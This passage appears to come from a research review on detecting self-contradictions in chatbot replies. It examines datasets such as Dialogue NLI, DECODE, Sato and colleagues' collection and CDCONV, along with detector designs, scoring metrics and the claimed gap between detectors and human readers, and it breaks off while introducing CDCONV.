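# Detecting self-contradiction in chatbot replies: how automatic detectors compare with human readers

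## What a self-contradiction is and how detectors are scored

A chatbot contradicts itself when one of its replies cannot be true together with something it said earlier in the same conversation. In an example from *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020), a person asked a chatbot what it did for a living, and it answered that it was "a stay at home mom". When the person asked how many kids it had, it replied that it didn't have any yet but planned on getting married soon.

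Errors like this are jarring, and Nie and colleagues argue that they make users lose trust in the chatbot. Researchers have responded by building detectors, which automatically label an utterance (one speaker's turn) as contradictory or not. Some detectors are language models that researchers trained further on labelled examples. Others are general-purpose large language models given plain-language instructions. A good detector could be used to measure how often a chatbot contradicts itself, or to block a contradictory reply before the user sees it. Whether detectors spot contradictions as well as human readers depends partly on what counts as a contradiction and how detectors are scored.

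Readers have to make several assumptions to see a conflict between the chatbot's two replies, because neither explicitly denies the other. They assume that a mom has a child, that both replies describe the same speaker at the same time, that this mom is raising children and not dogs, and that nobody is joking. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the replies may be compatible. For example, a woman who is mom to her partner's daughter could say that she has no kids of her own yet.

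So "cannot be true together" needs a loose reading. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) count two sentences as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true at once. They preferred this definition, which is closer to human intuition, to the strict logical one, which requires that no possible world make both sentences true. On their definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. The stay-at-home mom example also counts as a contradiction, whether or not she has a stepdaughter.

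The looser definition makes it less clear what counts as a self-contradiction. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates synthetic test conversations, includes an example in which an assistant calls something the "primary factor" and later "one of several factors". These statements are logically consistent, since a primary factor can be one of several, but *RankJudge* counts them as a subtle self-contradiction because the emphasis has shifted. A detector that ignores such pairs loses marks only under the looser definition.

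### Errors that look similar

A self-contradiction is a statement that cannot be true together with something the same speaker said earlier, unless the speaker has signalled a correction or a change of mind.

"The same speaker" excludes conflicts with the user. If the chatbot had asked the person from the doctor's office how she liked teaching, it would have contradicted her, not itself. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, label this error partner contradiction and have separate labels for replies that contradict common sense or established facts.

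Because a self-contradiction must conflict with something the chatbot said earlier, the definition excludes conflicts with anything outside the conversation. Research chatbots often have a persona, a short profile they are supposed to keep to. If the profile describes a father of two and the chatbot opens by claiming to be a stay-at-home mom, it contradicts the profile but not itself. Conflicts with facts about the world are also excluded. The chatbot's claim to be a mom was false from the start because it is a computer program, but it contradicted itself only when it gave the reply about kids. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CDCONV*, a benchmark of Chinese conversations, call conflicts with outside information extrinsic and conflicts inside the conversation intrinsic.

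Some intrinsic conflicts still fall outside the definition. A reply can contradict itself, as when a user asked one of the Chinese chatbots whether it had children and it answered that it did not, it only had a daughter. Role confusion, where a chatbot says something that would suit the user better, also falls outside. Zheng and colleagues read 200 conversations with two chatbots. Of the contradictions they found, 54% were conflicts with the dialogue history (all the utterances before the one being judged), 18% were role confusion and 16% were conflicts within a single reply. Most of the rest clashed with facts or with time-sensitive information. For the same conversations, a study that counts everything would report nearly twice as many contradictions as one that counts only conflicts with the history.

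The categories also overlap, because when a reply conflicts with itself, at least one half is likely to conflict with the history too. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) quote a chatbot that had just announced a trip to a new place. When asked about it, the chatbot said it had been there before, then said the place was in a country it had never visited.

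An unsupported claim is different from a contradicted one. If the mom had added that she lived in Ohio, nothing earlier would have supported or contradicted her. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking a chatbot's claims one by one, labels the two cases separately, as "lacking evidence" and "contradicted". It also keeps opinions on record. No reference text can settle whether somebody's favourite painter is Monet, but a later reply can still contradict that claim.

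If the chatbot had honestly corrected itself by saying, "Sorry, I misspoke, I'm not a mom and I don't have kids," the two statements would conflict just as much, but it would have withdrawn one of them. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, make a similar distinction for users who change their requests. They treat "change it to" as an explicit revision, and an incompatible request added without updating or cancelling the old one as an implicit conflict.

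One part of their scheme does not carry over to chatbots. Wang and colleagues also count a message as a revision when the user simply states a new value that is incompatible with the old one. That makes sense for requests, since users may change their orders. But a chatbot that says it is in Beijing and, two utterances later, says it is in Shanghai has not revised anything, and Zheng and colleagues class that pair as a contradiction.

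### Natural language inference, and what conversation adds

Many trained detectors grew out of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected about 570,000 sentence pairs. They showed paid workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). The same labels apply to statements in conversation. For example, "I am a stay at home mom" entails "I have a child", is neutral towards "My son is three" and contradicts "I have no kids". A contradiction detector needs only the contradiction label, so Nie and colleagues merged entailment and neutral into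 "non-contradiction".

Even when two sentences each stand alone, whether they contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both are about the same sinking, and otherwise the pair is neutral. Annotators (people paid to label examples) could always assume that both sentences describe one event, but Bowman and colleagues point out that a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg joining the Supreme Court would then contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today". They avoided this problem by tying both sentences to a single photographed scene. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, expected more trouble with abstract prose such as government documents, and were surprised at how well their annotators agreed.

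A conversation has no photo behind it, and its sentences depend on one another because speakers use pronouns and leave words out. Su, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling with Utterance ReWriter*, examined 2,000 Chinese conversations and found that 33.5% of utterances referred back to something earlier, 52.4% omitted words that the reader had to supply, and 29.7% did neither. English speakers drop subjects less often. In the spoken-dialogue benchmark *C3* (2025), the rate of missing subjects was 2.42% in English and 16.51% in Chinese. Pronouns were common in both languages, and more than 69.6% of the English dialogues contained references back.

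Whether two replies contradict each other can depend on words they leave out. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a chatbot says "I love to eat rice!" and later answers "I dislike!" to the question "Don't you like noodles?" The replies are consistent, but they look contradictory without the question. Another chatbot answers "Dogs, cats" when the user asks which animals it likes, and later says that it dislikes cats. These replies do contradict each other, but a reader needs the question to see it. Likewise, if the mom had answered the question about kids with "None yet", a detector that saw only her own two utterances would have had no evidence of the contradiction.

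A detector also has to work out who and what each utterance is about. *Towards Conversation Entailment* (Zhang and Chai, 2010) discusses a transcript in which a speaker describes her mother as very independent and still driving her own car, the listener says "Yeah", and the speaker adds "at age eighty-three". A reader needs the speaker's words from before and after the interruption to tell that the mother, not the speaker, is eighty-three. If the person from the doctor's office had been the stay-at-home mom, the chatbot's lack of kids would not have been a contradiction.

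Sato and colleagues report an example with the same problem as the sinking boats. A chatbot says it had a promising interview today and thinks it went well "because they called me back to set up an interview". The reply is consistent if this means a second interview, but contradicts itself if it means the same one, which has already happened.

### Keeping score

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 chatbot utterances, 40 of which contradict something the chatbot said earlier. The counts below are invented.

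| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Consistent | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from this table:

- Base rate, the share of all utterances that are contradictions: 40 / 1,000 = 4%.
- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right: (32 + 912) / 1,000 = 94.4%.
- Recall, the share of true contradictions that the detector flags: 32 / 40 = 80%.
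- Precision, the share of flagged utterances that are true contradictions: 32 / 80 = 40%.
- False-alarm rate, the share of consistent utterances that the detector wrongly flags: 48 / 960 = 5%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.53.

Accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never flagged anything would score 96%, better than this one, while missing all 40 contradictions, including the one about the stay-at-home mom. Its F1 would be 0 because it has no recall. F1 is also closer to the lower of precision and recall than a simple average would be (0.53 here, against 0.60).

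Precision, F1 and accuracy all change with the base rate. Many test sets are balanced, meaning that half the items are contradictions. If the same detector is given 500 contradictory and 500 consistent utterances, and its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it flags 400 contradictions and 25 consistent utterances. Precision rises from 40% to 94% and F1 from 0.53 to 0.86, while accuracy falls to 87.5%, even though the detector is no better or worse than before. The low base rate is the realistic one, at least for the two chatbots that Zheng and colleagues examined, whose conversations ran to about 30 turns and contained roughly one contradiction each.

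A trained detector typically outputs a probability, and its users choose the cut-off above which that counts as a flag. Nie and colleagues used 0.5 by default. Lowering the cut-off catches more contradictions but usually raises more false alarms, so recall is hard to interpret without the corresponding precision or false-alarm rate.

Annotators supply the answer key, so their reliability matters as well. Raw agreement flatters them when contradictions are rare. Two people who each flagged 4% of utterances at random would agree on about 92.3% of them (0.96² + 0.04²) without reading a word. Chance-corrected agreement, often written as kappa, takes this into account:

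kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two annotators agree on 97% of the utterances and chance agreement is 92.3%, kappa is (0.970 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.61. On a balanced set, where chance agreement is 50%, the same 97% would give 0.94. Fleiss' kappa works for larger groups of annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha, which Finch and colleagues use, is a similar measure. Bowman and colleagues obtained a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 for the contradiction label on stand-alone captions. Sato and colleagues' annotators, who judged chatbot replies in conversation, averaged between 0.405 and 0.465.

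### The claim of a gap

In 2020, Nie and colleagues concluded that there was "a large ability gap between our best automatic detectors and humans". They measured the detectors' performance but inferred human performance from the fact that at least three annotators had verified every test item.

Showing any gap between a detector and human readers requires scoring both on the same items under the same conditions, including the same dialogue history, definition of a contradiction and base rate. The human readers must also have had no part in choosing the items. If a test set keeps only items whose labels its annotators agreed on, those annotators will look perfect on it however hard the task is.

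## Tests on contradictions that people wrote

The claim of a gap comes from DECODE, a dataset made up mostly of contradictions that people wrote on request. Its main predecessor, Dialogue NLI, also used sentences written by people, but relied on a partly automatic procedure to label which ones contradicted each other.

### Dialogue NLI

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2019) uses Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between people who were each given a few sentences about a character to play. Paid workers summarised each of the 10,832 persona sentences as a triple of subject, relation and object, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have pet, dog). A program then gave the same triple to utterances by anyone playing that character if the utterance mentioned the object or closely resembled the persona sentence. For example, "No, but my dog sometimes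 does" was also labelled (i, have pet, dog).

The program labeled pairs of sentences by comparing their triples. Two sentences with the same triple counted as entailment. They counted as a contradiction if their triples differed in a way the researchers had listed as incompatible, such as "like" against "dislike" or "short" against "tall". The program also made contradictions by changing numbers, such as the number of sisters a speaker had from three to four. This produced 310,110 pairs for training, about 110,000 of them contradictions, and 16,500 for testing.

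Welleck and colleagues defined contradiction broadly, counting two utterances as contradictory if the same character would be unlikely to say both. Under this definition, "I'm a lawyer" contradicts "I'm a doctor", although a few people are both.

Their best model, a neural network called ESIM, correctly labelled 88.2% of the test pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The researchers then asked three workers to label every test pair and kept only those where at least two workers agreed with the automatic label. A quarter of the pairs failed this check. On the 12,376 that passed, the same model scored 92.5%. Removing the disputed pairs therefore raised the model's score by about four points, so this kind of filter affects the detector's score as well as the human score when the two are compared.

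Many of the model's remaining mistakes look easy to avoid. It labelled "hawaii is where i reside" as neutral towards "i do not drive because i live in new york", and failed to flag a conflict between eating only vegan food and eating ham. ESIM scored 99.7% when it was given the triples instead of the sentences, so its difficulty was almost entirely in working out what each sentence asserted, rather than in comparing the assertions.

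Welleck and colleagues also trained a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It scored 51.5% on the filtered test, while always guessing the most common label scored 35.0%. The second sentence therefore contained clues to the label, which a model can exploit without comparing the two sentences. The problem was worse in the photo-caption corpus of Bowman and colleagues, where workers had written sentences to fit a requested label. There, a model that saw only the second sentence scored 69%.

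Dialogue NLI tested detectors for conversation on a narrow range of contradictions. Almost all of them concerned personal facts that fit in a triple, and each had to be visible in two sentences taken out of their conversation.

### How DECODE was built

Nie and colleagues wanted contradictions of any kind within whole conversations. They showed workers the start of a two-person conversation from one of four existing collections and asked them to add one or two utterances, the last of which had to contradict something its speaker had said earlier. The workers also marked every earlier utterance involved in the contradiction. These utterances are the "supporting evidence" that a detector should find.

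In one of the resulting dialogues, a person describes a weekend with old friends, and a second person replies, "Well I hope you guys continue to stay in touch." The first person remarks that friends sometimes grow apart. The second answers, "Yeah, that's true. You should forget about them and go on with your life." This reply is strange after the earlier good wishes, and the dataset labels it a contradiction. But "Yeah, that's true" could also mean that the speaker has changed their mind, which would not be a self-contradiction in the sense used here.

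Workers had to correctly label five practice dialogues before they could contribute, and each could write at most 20 examples. They produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues. For the development and test sets, three other workers checked each contradiction, and the researchers kept only those that all three confirmed. The contradictions in the training set went unchecked.

Nie and colleagues sampled the consistent dialogues from the same four collections, matching the lengths of the contradictory ones, to make a balanced test set of 4,216 dialogues. Workers instructed to contradict wrote the last line of every contradictory dialogue, while the last lines of the consistent ones came from people who were just having a conversation. A detector could therefore score well by telling these two kinds of writing apart, without recognizing contradictions.

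For a second test set, workers talked to a range of research chatbots from around 2020 and marked any utterance in which the chatbot contradicted itself. Some had instructions to provoke contradictions. After three more workers checked the labels, the set had 764 dialogues, half of which end in a contradiction, such as the stay-at-home mom with no kids. No detector in the study trained on these dialogues, so they show whether what detectors learn from human-written contradictions carries over to the errors chatbots make in practice.

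### Two detector designs

Nie and colleagues compared two ways of turning a language model into a detector. Both use a classifier, f, which takes two pieces of text and returns the probability that the second contradicts the first. The two methods differ in what they use as the first piece of text.

The whole-history detector joins all the earlier utterances into one long text, with markers to show who is speaking, and compares that text with the last utterance:

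score = f([u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁], uₙ)

Here uₙ is the utterance being judged, and u₀ to uₙ₋₁ are the utterances before it. The classifier receives all of this context, including the other speaker's questions, but has to learn which parts matter.

The pairwise detector never sees the conversation as a whole. It takes the set S of earlier utterances by the same speaker, compares each of them separately with the last utterance, and keeps the highest score:

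score = max { f(uᵢ, uₙ) : uᵢ in S }

Both designs use the default cut-off of 0.5. The pairwise detector can also list, as evidence, every earlier utterance whose own score exceeds a cut-off.

The stay-at-home mom conversation makes a convenient example, because the chatbot spoke only three times. To judge its last utterance, the detector makes two comparisons. The scores here are invented:

| Earlier utterance | Last utterance | Score |
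|---|---|---|
| What do you do for a living? | I don't have any kids yet… | 0.02 |
| I am a stay at home mom. | I don't have any kids yet… | 0.93 |

The maximum is 0.93, so the detector flags the last utterance and gives "I am a stay at home mom" as the evidence. The average, 0.475, would have missed the contradiction. Using the maximum makes sense because one conflicting statement is enough for a contradiction, however many harmless things the speaker has also said.

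But every extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs and its errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% with two earlier utterances to check and 18% with 20.

The pairwise detector also cannot detect contradictions that emerge only when three or more statements are read together. Suppose a speaker says that Ben is older than her, that Ana is older than Ben, and that she is older than Ana. No two of these statements conflict, but they cannot all be true. The detector also ignores everything the other speaker says, so it cannot use a question to interpret a short answer. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation.

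### Scores on the two test sets

The table gives the main results, in percentages, for detectors based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. In the "with evidence" column, an answer counts as right only if the detector also picks out exactly the utterances that the writer marked. "All five" means DECODE and four NLI datasets, including Dialogue NLI.

| Detector | Training data | Human-written | Human-written, with evidence | Chatbot dialogues |
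|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-history | All five | 97.5 | – | 77.1 |
| Whole-history | DECODE | 96.9 | – | 70.0 |
| Whole-history | Dialogue NLI | 57.2 | – | 60.3 |
| Pairwise | All five | 94.2 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Pairwise | DECODE | 93.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 |
| Pairwise | Dialogue NLI | 76.5 | 63.1 | 75.3 |
| Always "no contradiction" | – | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The whole-history detector scores higher than the pairwise detector on human-written dialogues. Its best version, trained on four of the five datasets, reached 98.0%. The pairwise detector scores higher on chatbot dialogues. When DECODE is the only training data, the whole-history detector scores 27 points lower on chatbot dialogues than on human-written ones, and the pairwise detector less than nine points lower.

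High scores on human-written contradictions were also a poor guide to which detector would work best on chatbots. Nie and colleagues built pairwise detectors from three more language models. The one based on BART scored highest of any pairwise detector on the human-written contradictions, at 94.5%, but only 79.2% on chatbot dialogues, well behind RoBERTa.

The training data also mattered. A pairwise detector trained on Dialogue NLI, which has hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs about personal details such as pets, jobs and sisters, did about as well as one trained on photo captions and other general text (76.5% against 77.4% on human-written dialogues, and 75.3% against 73.2% on chatbot ones). Using DECODE's 27,184 training dialogues instead raised both scores by at least nine points.

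Both test sets are balanced, which makes the detectors look more precise than they would be in use. When Nie and colleagues ran the best pairwise detector on every chatbot utterance in the original conversations, only 24% of its flags were correct.

In the evidence column, always answering "no contradiction" scores 50%, because the consistent half of the test has no evidence to find. The pairwise detector trained on DECODE scores about 12 points lower when it also has to find the evidence. If the same cut-off applies to verdicts and evidence, that whole drop comes from the contradictory half, which means the detector gave the right verdict but the wrong evidence for about a quarter of the contradictions. Some of these answers may have been nearly right, since the score gives no credit for finding one of two marked utterances, or for finding both and adding a third.

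### Deleting the contradiction

Nie and colleagues suspected that the whole-history detector's high scores overstated its understanding, so they altered the contradictory test dialogues in two ways and released both altered sets with the rest of DECODE.

The researchers made one set of 2,079 dialogues by inserting two random utterances between the conflicting ones, which kept the contradiction but moved the earlier statement further back. They made the other set, of 2,011 dialogues, from the same originals by deleting the turns that the writer had marked as evidence and leaving the last utterance unchanged. This removed the contradiction, so the correct answer became "no contradiction".

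In one dialogue, a speaker says that a meal was Brussels sprouts and liver, and the other replies, "Oh, disgusting." The second speaker later says that Brussels sprouts and liver sound delicious. Removing the exchange that contains "Oh, disgusting" also removes the contradiction.

| | Original test | Two turns added | Contradicted turns deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-history | 96.9% | 97.5% | 34.4% |
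| Pairwise | 93.2% | 91.5% | 78.4% |

A detector that ignored the history and only recognised lines written to contradict would do almost perfectly on the original test and on the dialogues with added turns. After the deletion it would get nearly everything wrong, because the suspicious last line is still there. The whole-history detector comes close to this pattern. It flagged 65.6% of the dialogues in which the contradiction no longer existed, whereas a coin toss would have flagged about 50%.

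Nie and colleagues conclude that the detector had overfitted to superficial patterns in the training data. They do not identify the patterns, but an obvious possible source is that only the contradictory dialogues ended with lines written specifically for the dataset.

The deletion test has two possible flaws. First, deleting turns can leave a dialogue that is consistent but odd, and a detector might react to the oddness. In the conversation about the meal, the deleted exchange also named the food, so the last speaker now praises liver that nobody has mentioned. Second, the researchers assumed that deleting the marked turns removed the whole contradiction, and they report no human check of the altered dialogues. If a writer forgot to mark one of the conflicting utterances, a correct flag would be counted as an error. These flaws could explain part of the pairwise detector's 21.6% error rate.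 They are less likely to explain why the whole-history detector made three times as many errors on the same dialogues. Its sharp drop on chatbot dialogues also suggests a weakness in the detector itself.

The whole-history detector may have scored lower because its input included the other speaker's utterances. When Nie and colleagues removed them, its score on chatbot dialogues rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, still far below the pairwise detector's 84.7%. Most of the pairwise detector's advantage therefore came from comparing utterances one pair at a time. This forces it to check two particular statements for a conflict, although, given the 21.6% error rate, it may also have learned some shortcuts.

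### What the claim of a gap rested on

Nie and colleagues made the claim in a December 2020 preprint and kept the wording in the 2021 conference version. They cite detector scores of 80.86% on human-written dialogues with evidence and 84.69% on chatbot dialogues. They call the first score the best result, although their detector based on another model, Electra, reached 81.19%. They infer from the annotators' checks that "humans are able to swiftly identify such contradictions".

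The paper reports no timings to support the word "swiftly", and no test in which new readers judged the same dialogues as the detectors. The implicit human score of 100% comes from how the items were selected. All three verifiers agreed on only about 65% of the contradictions they checked, and the test excluded the rest. A fourth reader might well have missed some of the contradictions in the test or flagged some of the consistent dialogues.

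The size of the gap also depends on which detector score is used. If human readers make no errors, the gap is 19 points on the evidence score and 15 on chatbot dialogues. On human-written dialogues without the evidence requirement, it is less than six points for the best pairwise detector and two for the best whole-history one. The deletion test gave Nie and colleagues good reason to distrust the whole-history result. The pairwise detector's score of 94.5% is harder to dismiss, and the passage about the gap does not mention it.

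The evidence score is the weakest basis for comparing detectors with people. For each dialogue, the answer key is the set of utterances that one writer marked. The verifiers confirmed that a contradiction existed, but the paper does not report whether they would have marked the same utterances. In a long conversation, two careful readers could easily agree that a speaker had contradicted herself but disagree about whether one earlier remark or two were involved. Nobody has measured how often that happens, so we don't know what a good human score would be, though it is probably below 100%.

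The chatbot dialogues are better evidence because they contain real errors and require only a verdict, but they also have faults. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Bot Response Contradiction Detection via Utterance Rewriting*, found that about a third of the consistent dialogues contained just one human utterance and one chatbot utterance. A chatbot that has spoken only once has no earlier utterance to contradict, so a pairwise detector has nothing to compare. If the pairwise detector got all of these dialogues right by default, its accuracy on the rest was about 82%, slightly below the 84.7% for the full set.

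### Later results on DECODE

Jin and colleagues rebuilt the chatbot test from the same conversations. They cut each conversation off after every chatbot utterance, which gave 1,889 partial dialogues, and had workers label these from scratch and mark the evidence. If the workers were still not unanimous after two rounds, the researchers decided. They found 453 contradictions and paired them with 453 consistent dialogues to make a balanced test.

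On this test, 89.4% of the contradictions that a pairwise RoBERTa detector flagged were real (its precision), and it found 70.6% of all the contradictions (its recall). These figures work out to an accuracy of about 81%.

The design missed some contradictions because it processes utterances out of context. In one conversation about Johnny Cash, the chatbot says that it never got to see him play. The person wishes they could go to one of his concerts, and the chatbot replies, "I have not been since last year though." Without the person's remark, it is unclear that the chatbot is referring to a concert.

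The missing context helped the detector only when it was written into complete sentences. Jin and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, attaching the preceding human utterance to each chatbot utterance, and F1 fell from 78.9% to 76.0%. F1 rose to 80.9% when they used a second language model to rewrite each utterance so that it made sense alone, which turned the chatbot's reply into a statement about not having been to Johnny Cash's concert since last year.

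Even after the rewrite, the detector missed some contradictions. One chatbot said that it had two daughters and, when asked how old they were, answered "4, 5, and 8". The detector also missed some cases that Jin and colleagues described as hard even for people to judge. In one of these, a chatbot said that it had been to the mall with its mom and later said that it didn't have much time for shopping. Such cases cast doubt on the assumption that human readers would score 100%.

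Sato and colleagues retrained the pairwise design in 2024, adding DECODE's development set to the training data. It scored 95.8% on the human-written test and 82.9% on the original chatbot dialogues. With about half as much training data, it scored 95.2% on the human-written test but only 74.9% on the chatbot dialogues. Scores on the human-written test were by then so close to the maximum that they hardly differed between two versions that were eight points apart on real chatbot errors.

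All of these scores come from models that are small by current standards. The version of RoBERTa that Jin and colleagues used has about 330 million parameters and was trained on a few tens of thousands of examples. The scores reflect the detectors available when the original claim was made more than they reflect current ones. Wang and colleagues still listed both DECODE and Dialogue NLI as earlier work on conflict detection in 2026, but when Lewis and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other recent language models in 2025, they used contradictions that chatbots had produced.

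## Tests on contradictions that chatbots wrote

DECODE contains only 382 contradictions that chatbots wrote, enough to test a detector but too few to train one. Two later collections are much larger. Sato and colleagues gathered English replies from eight chatbots, and Zheng and colleagues gathered Chinese replies from two. Researchers could use these collections to train detectors on real chatbot errors and to compare those errors with the ones people write on request.

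### Provoking errors with follow-up questions

Sato and colleagues began by looking for situations in which chatbots often contradict themselves. They read 50 of DECODE's chatbot-written contradictions and found that half were answers to follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the chatbot has already said.

In one conversation from the researchers' collection, speaker A says, "I hurt my toe doing ballet." After a short exchange about the pain, speaker B asks, "Do you do ballet practice often?" The researchers had chatbots answer as speaker A. One replied that it didn't do ballet and had only been watching a performance. Another replied that it had never done ballet but loved the music.

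These conversations came from an existing collection of chats between people, so a person had written the statement that the chatbot contradicted. In the stay-at-home mom example, the chatbot wrote both statements. Continuing a person's side of a conversation consistently may be harder or easier for a chatbot than staying consistent with its own words, and the study does not compare the two.

To find follow-up questions automatically, the researchers used a language model, Blenderbot, to estimate how probable a question was after different versions of the dialogue history. They then calculated a ratio:

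follow-up score = P(question | history without the utterances in between) / P(question | history without the earlier statement)

Removing the exchange about the pain should hardly change the probability of the question about ballet practice, but removing the statement about ballet should lower it a lot. If the probability were 0.0008 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second (invented figures), the ratio would be 8. The ratio stays low when the question has nothing to do with the earlier statement, because removing that statement makes little difference.

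A pilot study suggested that the ratio helps find questions that lead chatbots to contradict themselves. Ten annotators judged each chatbot reply to high-scoring and randomly chosen questions. When the earlier statement was three utterances back, at least two annotators saw a contradiction in 20.1% of replies to high-scoring questions and 11.0% of replies to random ones.

For the main collection, the researchers took the 4,350 highest-scoring excerpts and had all eight chatbots answer each one. Three annotators then compared every reply with the earlier statement. A reply counted as contradictory if at least two annotators saw a contradiction, and as consistent only if none did. This produced 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent replies. The researchers left out replies that only one annotator marked as contradictory, about a fifth of the total, which removed many borderline cases that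 a detector would have to classify in real use.

### Training on one kind of contradiction and testing on the other

Sato and colleagues trained two pairwise RoBERTa detectors, one on DECODE's human-written contradictions and the other on chatbot replies. Each training set had 8,023 contradictory and 8,023 consistent examples. To test the second detector on each chatbot, they trained it only on replies from the other seven and removed any training examples that shared a conversation with the test examples.

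The test for each chatbot had 100 contradictory and 100 consistent replies. Both detectors received a reply together with the earlier statement the question was about, so they did not have to search the dialogue history for it. The researchers also built smaller tests from two other collections of conversations, Topical-Chat and DailyDialog, using questions of any kind.

| Test set | Trained on human-written contradictions | Trained on chatbot-written contradictions |
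|---|---|---|
| DECODE, human-written | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| Eight chatbots, follow-up questions | 54.0–65.5% | 69.0–80.0% |
| Seven chatbots, other conversations | 52–68% | 64–82% |
| DECODE, chatbot dialogues | 74.9% | 78.7% |

On the follow-up questions, the human-trained detector did little better than chance, averaging 59% over the eight chatbots. Using all of DECODE nearly doubled its training data but raised that average only to 61%. The chatbot-trained detector averaged 75%, although its training data included no replies from the chatbot it was tested on.

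The chatbot-trained detector did 11 points worse on human-written contradictions. Some of that difference may come from the shortcuts that DECODE's deletion test pointed to, which a detector trained on chatbot replies cannot learn.

### Replies chosen to look contradictory

The scores on the eight chatbots make the human-trained detector look weaker than it is, because of how Sato and colleagues chose the replies. Each chatbot produced 100 candidate answers to each question. To find contradictions more efficiently, the researchers showed annotators only the candidate that Nie and colleagues' detector rated most likely to be contradictory.

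Suppose that all 100 answers to the ballet question are consistent. The annotators see the one that the detector scored as most likely to be contradictory, and they label it consistent, so it goes into the consistent half of the test. That half therefore contains many of the detector's likeliest false alarms. The contradictory replies were also selected for their high scores, and a detector that gives high scores to both halves cannot separate them. The human-trained detector in the experiment was new, but it had the same design and training data as the original, so it probably made many of the same mistakes. The chatbot-trained detector, by contrast, had learned from replies selected in the same way.

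Two other results fit this explanation. On DECODE's own chatbot dialogues, which did not go through the selection, the chatbot-trained detector led by only four points. A detector trained on all of DECODE beat it on these dialogues, scoring 82.9%. Sato and colleagues suggest a different reason, that DECODE's training data and its chatbot dialogues both feature people meeting for the first time. Both reasons could apply.

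The researchers also trained a detector on photo captions and other general text, with no dialogue. On human-written contradictions it scored 77.7%, far below the 95.2% of the detector trained on DECODE. But it averaged 63% on the eight chatbots, slightly above the DECODE detector's 59%. On DECODE's chatbot dialogues it scored 72.9%, slightly below the DECODE detector's 74.9%. Both differences on chatbot text are small, but they fit the pattern we would expect if the selection worked against detectors trained on DECODE in particular.

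A score of 54% is therefore a poor estimate of how such a detector would do on ordinary chatbot replies. Detectors still score lower on contradictions written by chatbots than on those written by people, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline comparison. The pairwise detector that Nie and colleagues built scored more than eight points lower on chatbot dialogues, which had not been selected in that way.

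### How chatbot errors differ

People asked to contradict a conversation usually write one clear statement that conflicts with an earlier one, but chatbots' contradictions are often less clear. Sato and colleagues checked 50 contradictory replies from each of eight chatbots for conflicts within the reply itself, such as claiming both to have visited a place and never to have been to the country it is in. Seven chatbots had at least four such replies, including one version of Blenderbot with 12. ChatGPT had none, and neither did a sample of 200 human-written contradictions from DECODE.

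A reply like this may be hard for a pairwise detector because part of it agrees with the earlier statement, but the study does not report whether detectors miss these replies more often than others.

Chatbots also present the other speaker's facts as their own. In one conversation, speaker B describes taking photos in the snow at the weekend, and speaker A replies that it rained all weekend where A was. Asked about the weekend, a chatbot answering as speaker B said, "we got to enjoy the cold rain!" The reply sounds natural in the conversation, which did mention rain, but only speaker A had reported any.

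Sato and colleagues suggest that chatbots contradicted themselves because they confused a factual statement accompanying the question with their own side of the conversation. The evidence on how often this happens is thin. When the question came with a factual statement, whether about the person asking or anything else, an average of 2.49 of the eight chatbots contradicted themselves, compared with 2.36 when it did not. The difference was slightly larger between questions with and without "how" (2.60 against 2.39), although the word gives chatbots no statement to confuse with their own.

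*Am I Me or You?* (2021) describes chatbots that took on the name, role or activities of the character they were talking to. One chatbot, playing a guest, told a thief, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!" An error like this is a self-contradiction only if it conflicts with something the chatbot has already said about itself.

Sato and colleagues linked only one difference, ambiguity, directly to detector failures. Annotators split more often over chatbot-written contradictions than over human-written ones, so the researchers treated a split vote as a sign of ambiguity. Votes were split on 51.3% of the 1,377 contradictions that only the chatbot-trained detector caught, compared with 43.3% of the 4,378 that both detectors caught. Ambiguous replies are therefore part of what the human-trained detector misses, but they can't be the main part, since nearly half of the contradictions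 it missed had unanimous votes.

### CDCONV: contradictions in Chinese

Zheng and colleagues also provoked contradictions, but they let the chatbots write both conflicting replies. Their dataset, CDCONV, has 11,660 short conversations, each with one of two chatbots, EVA or PLATO. The chatbot replies to a human-written opening message, usually a question. A program then generates the user's second message, and the chatbot replies again. Annotators judged the final reply.

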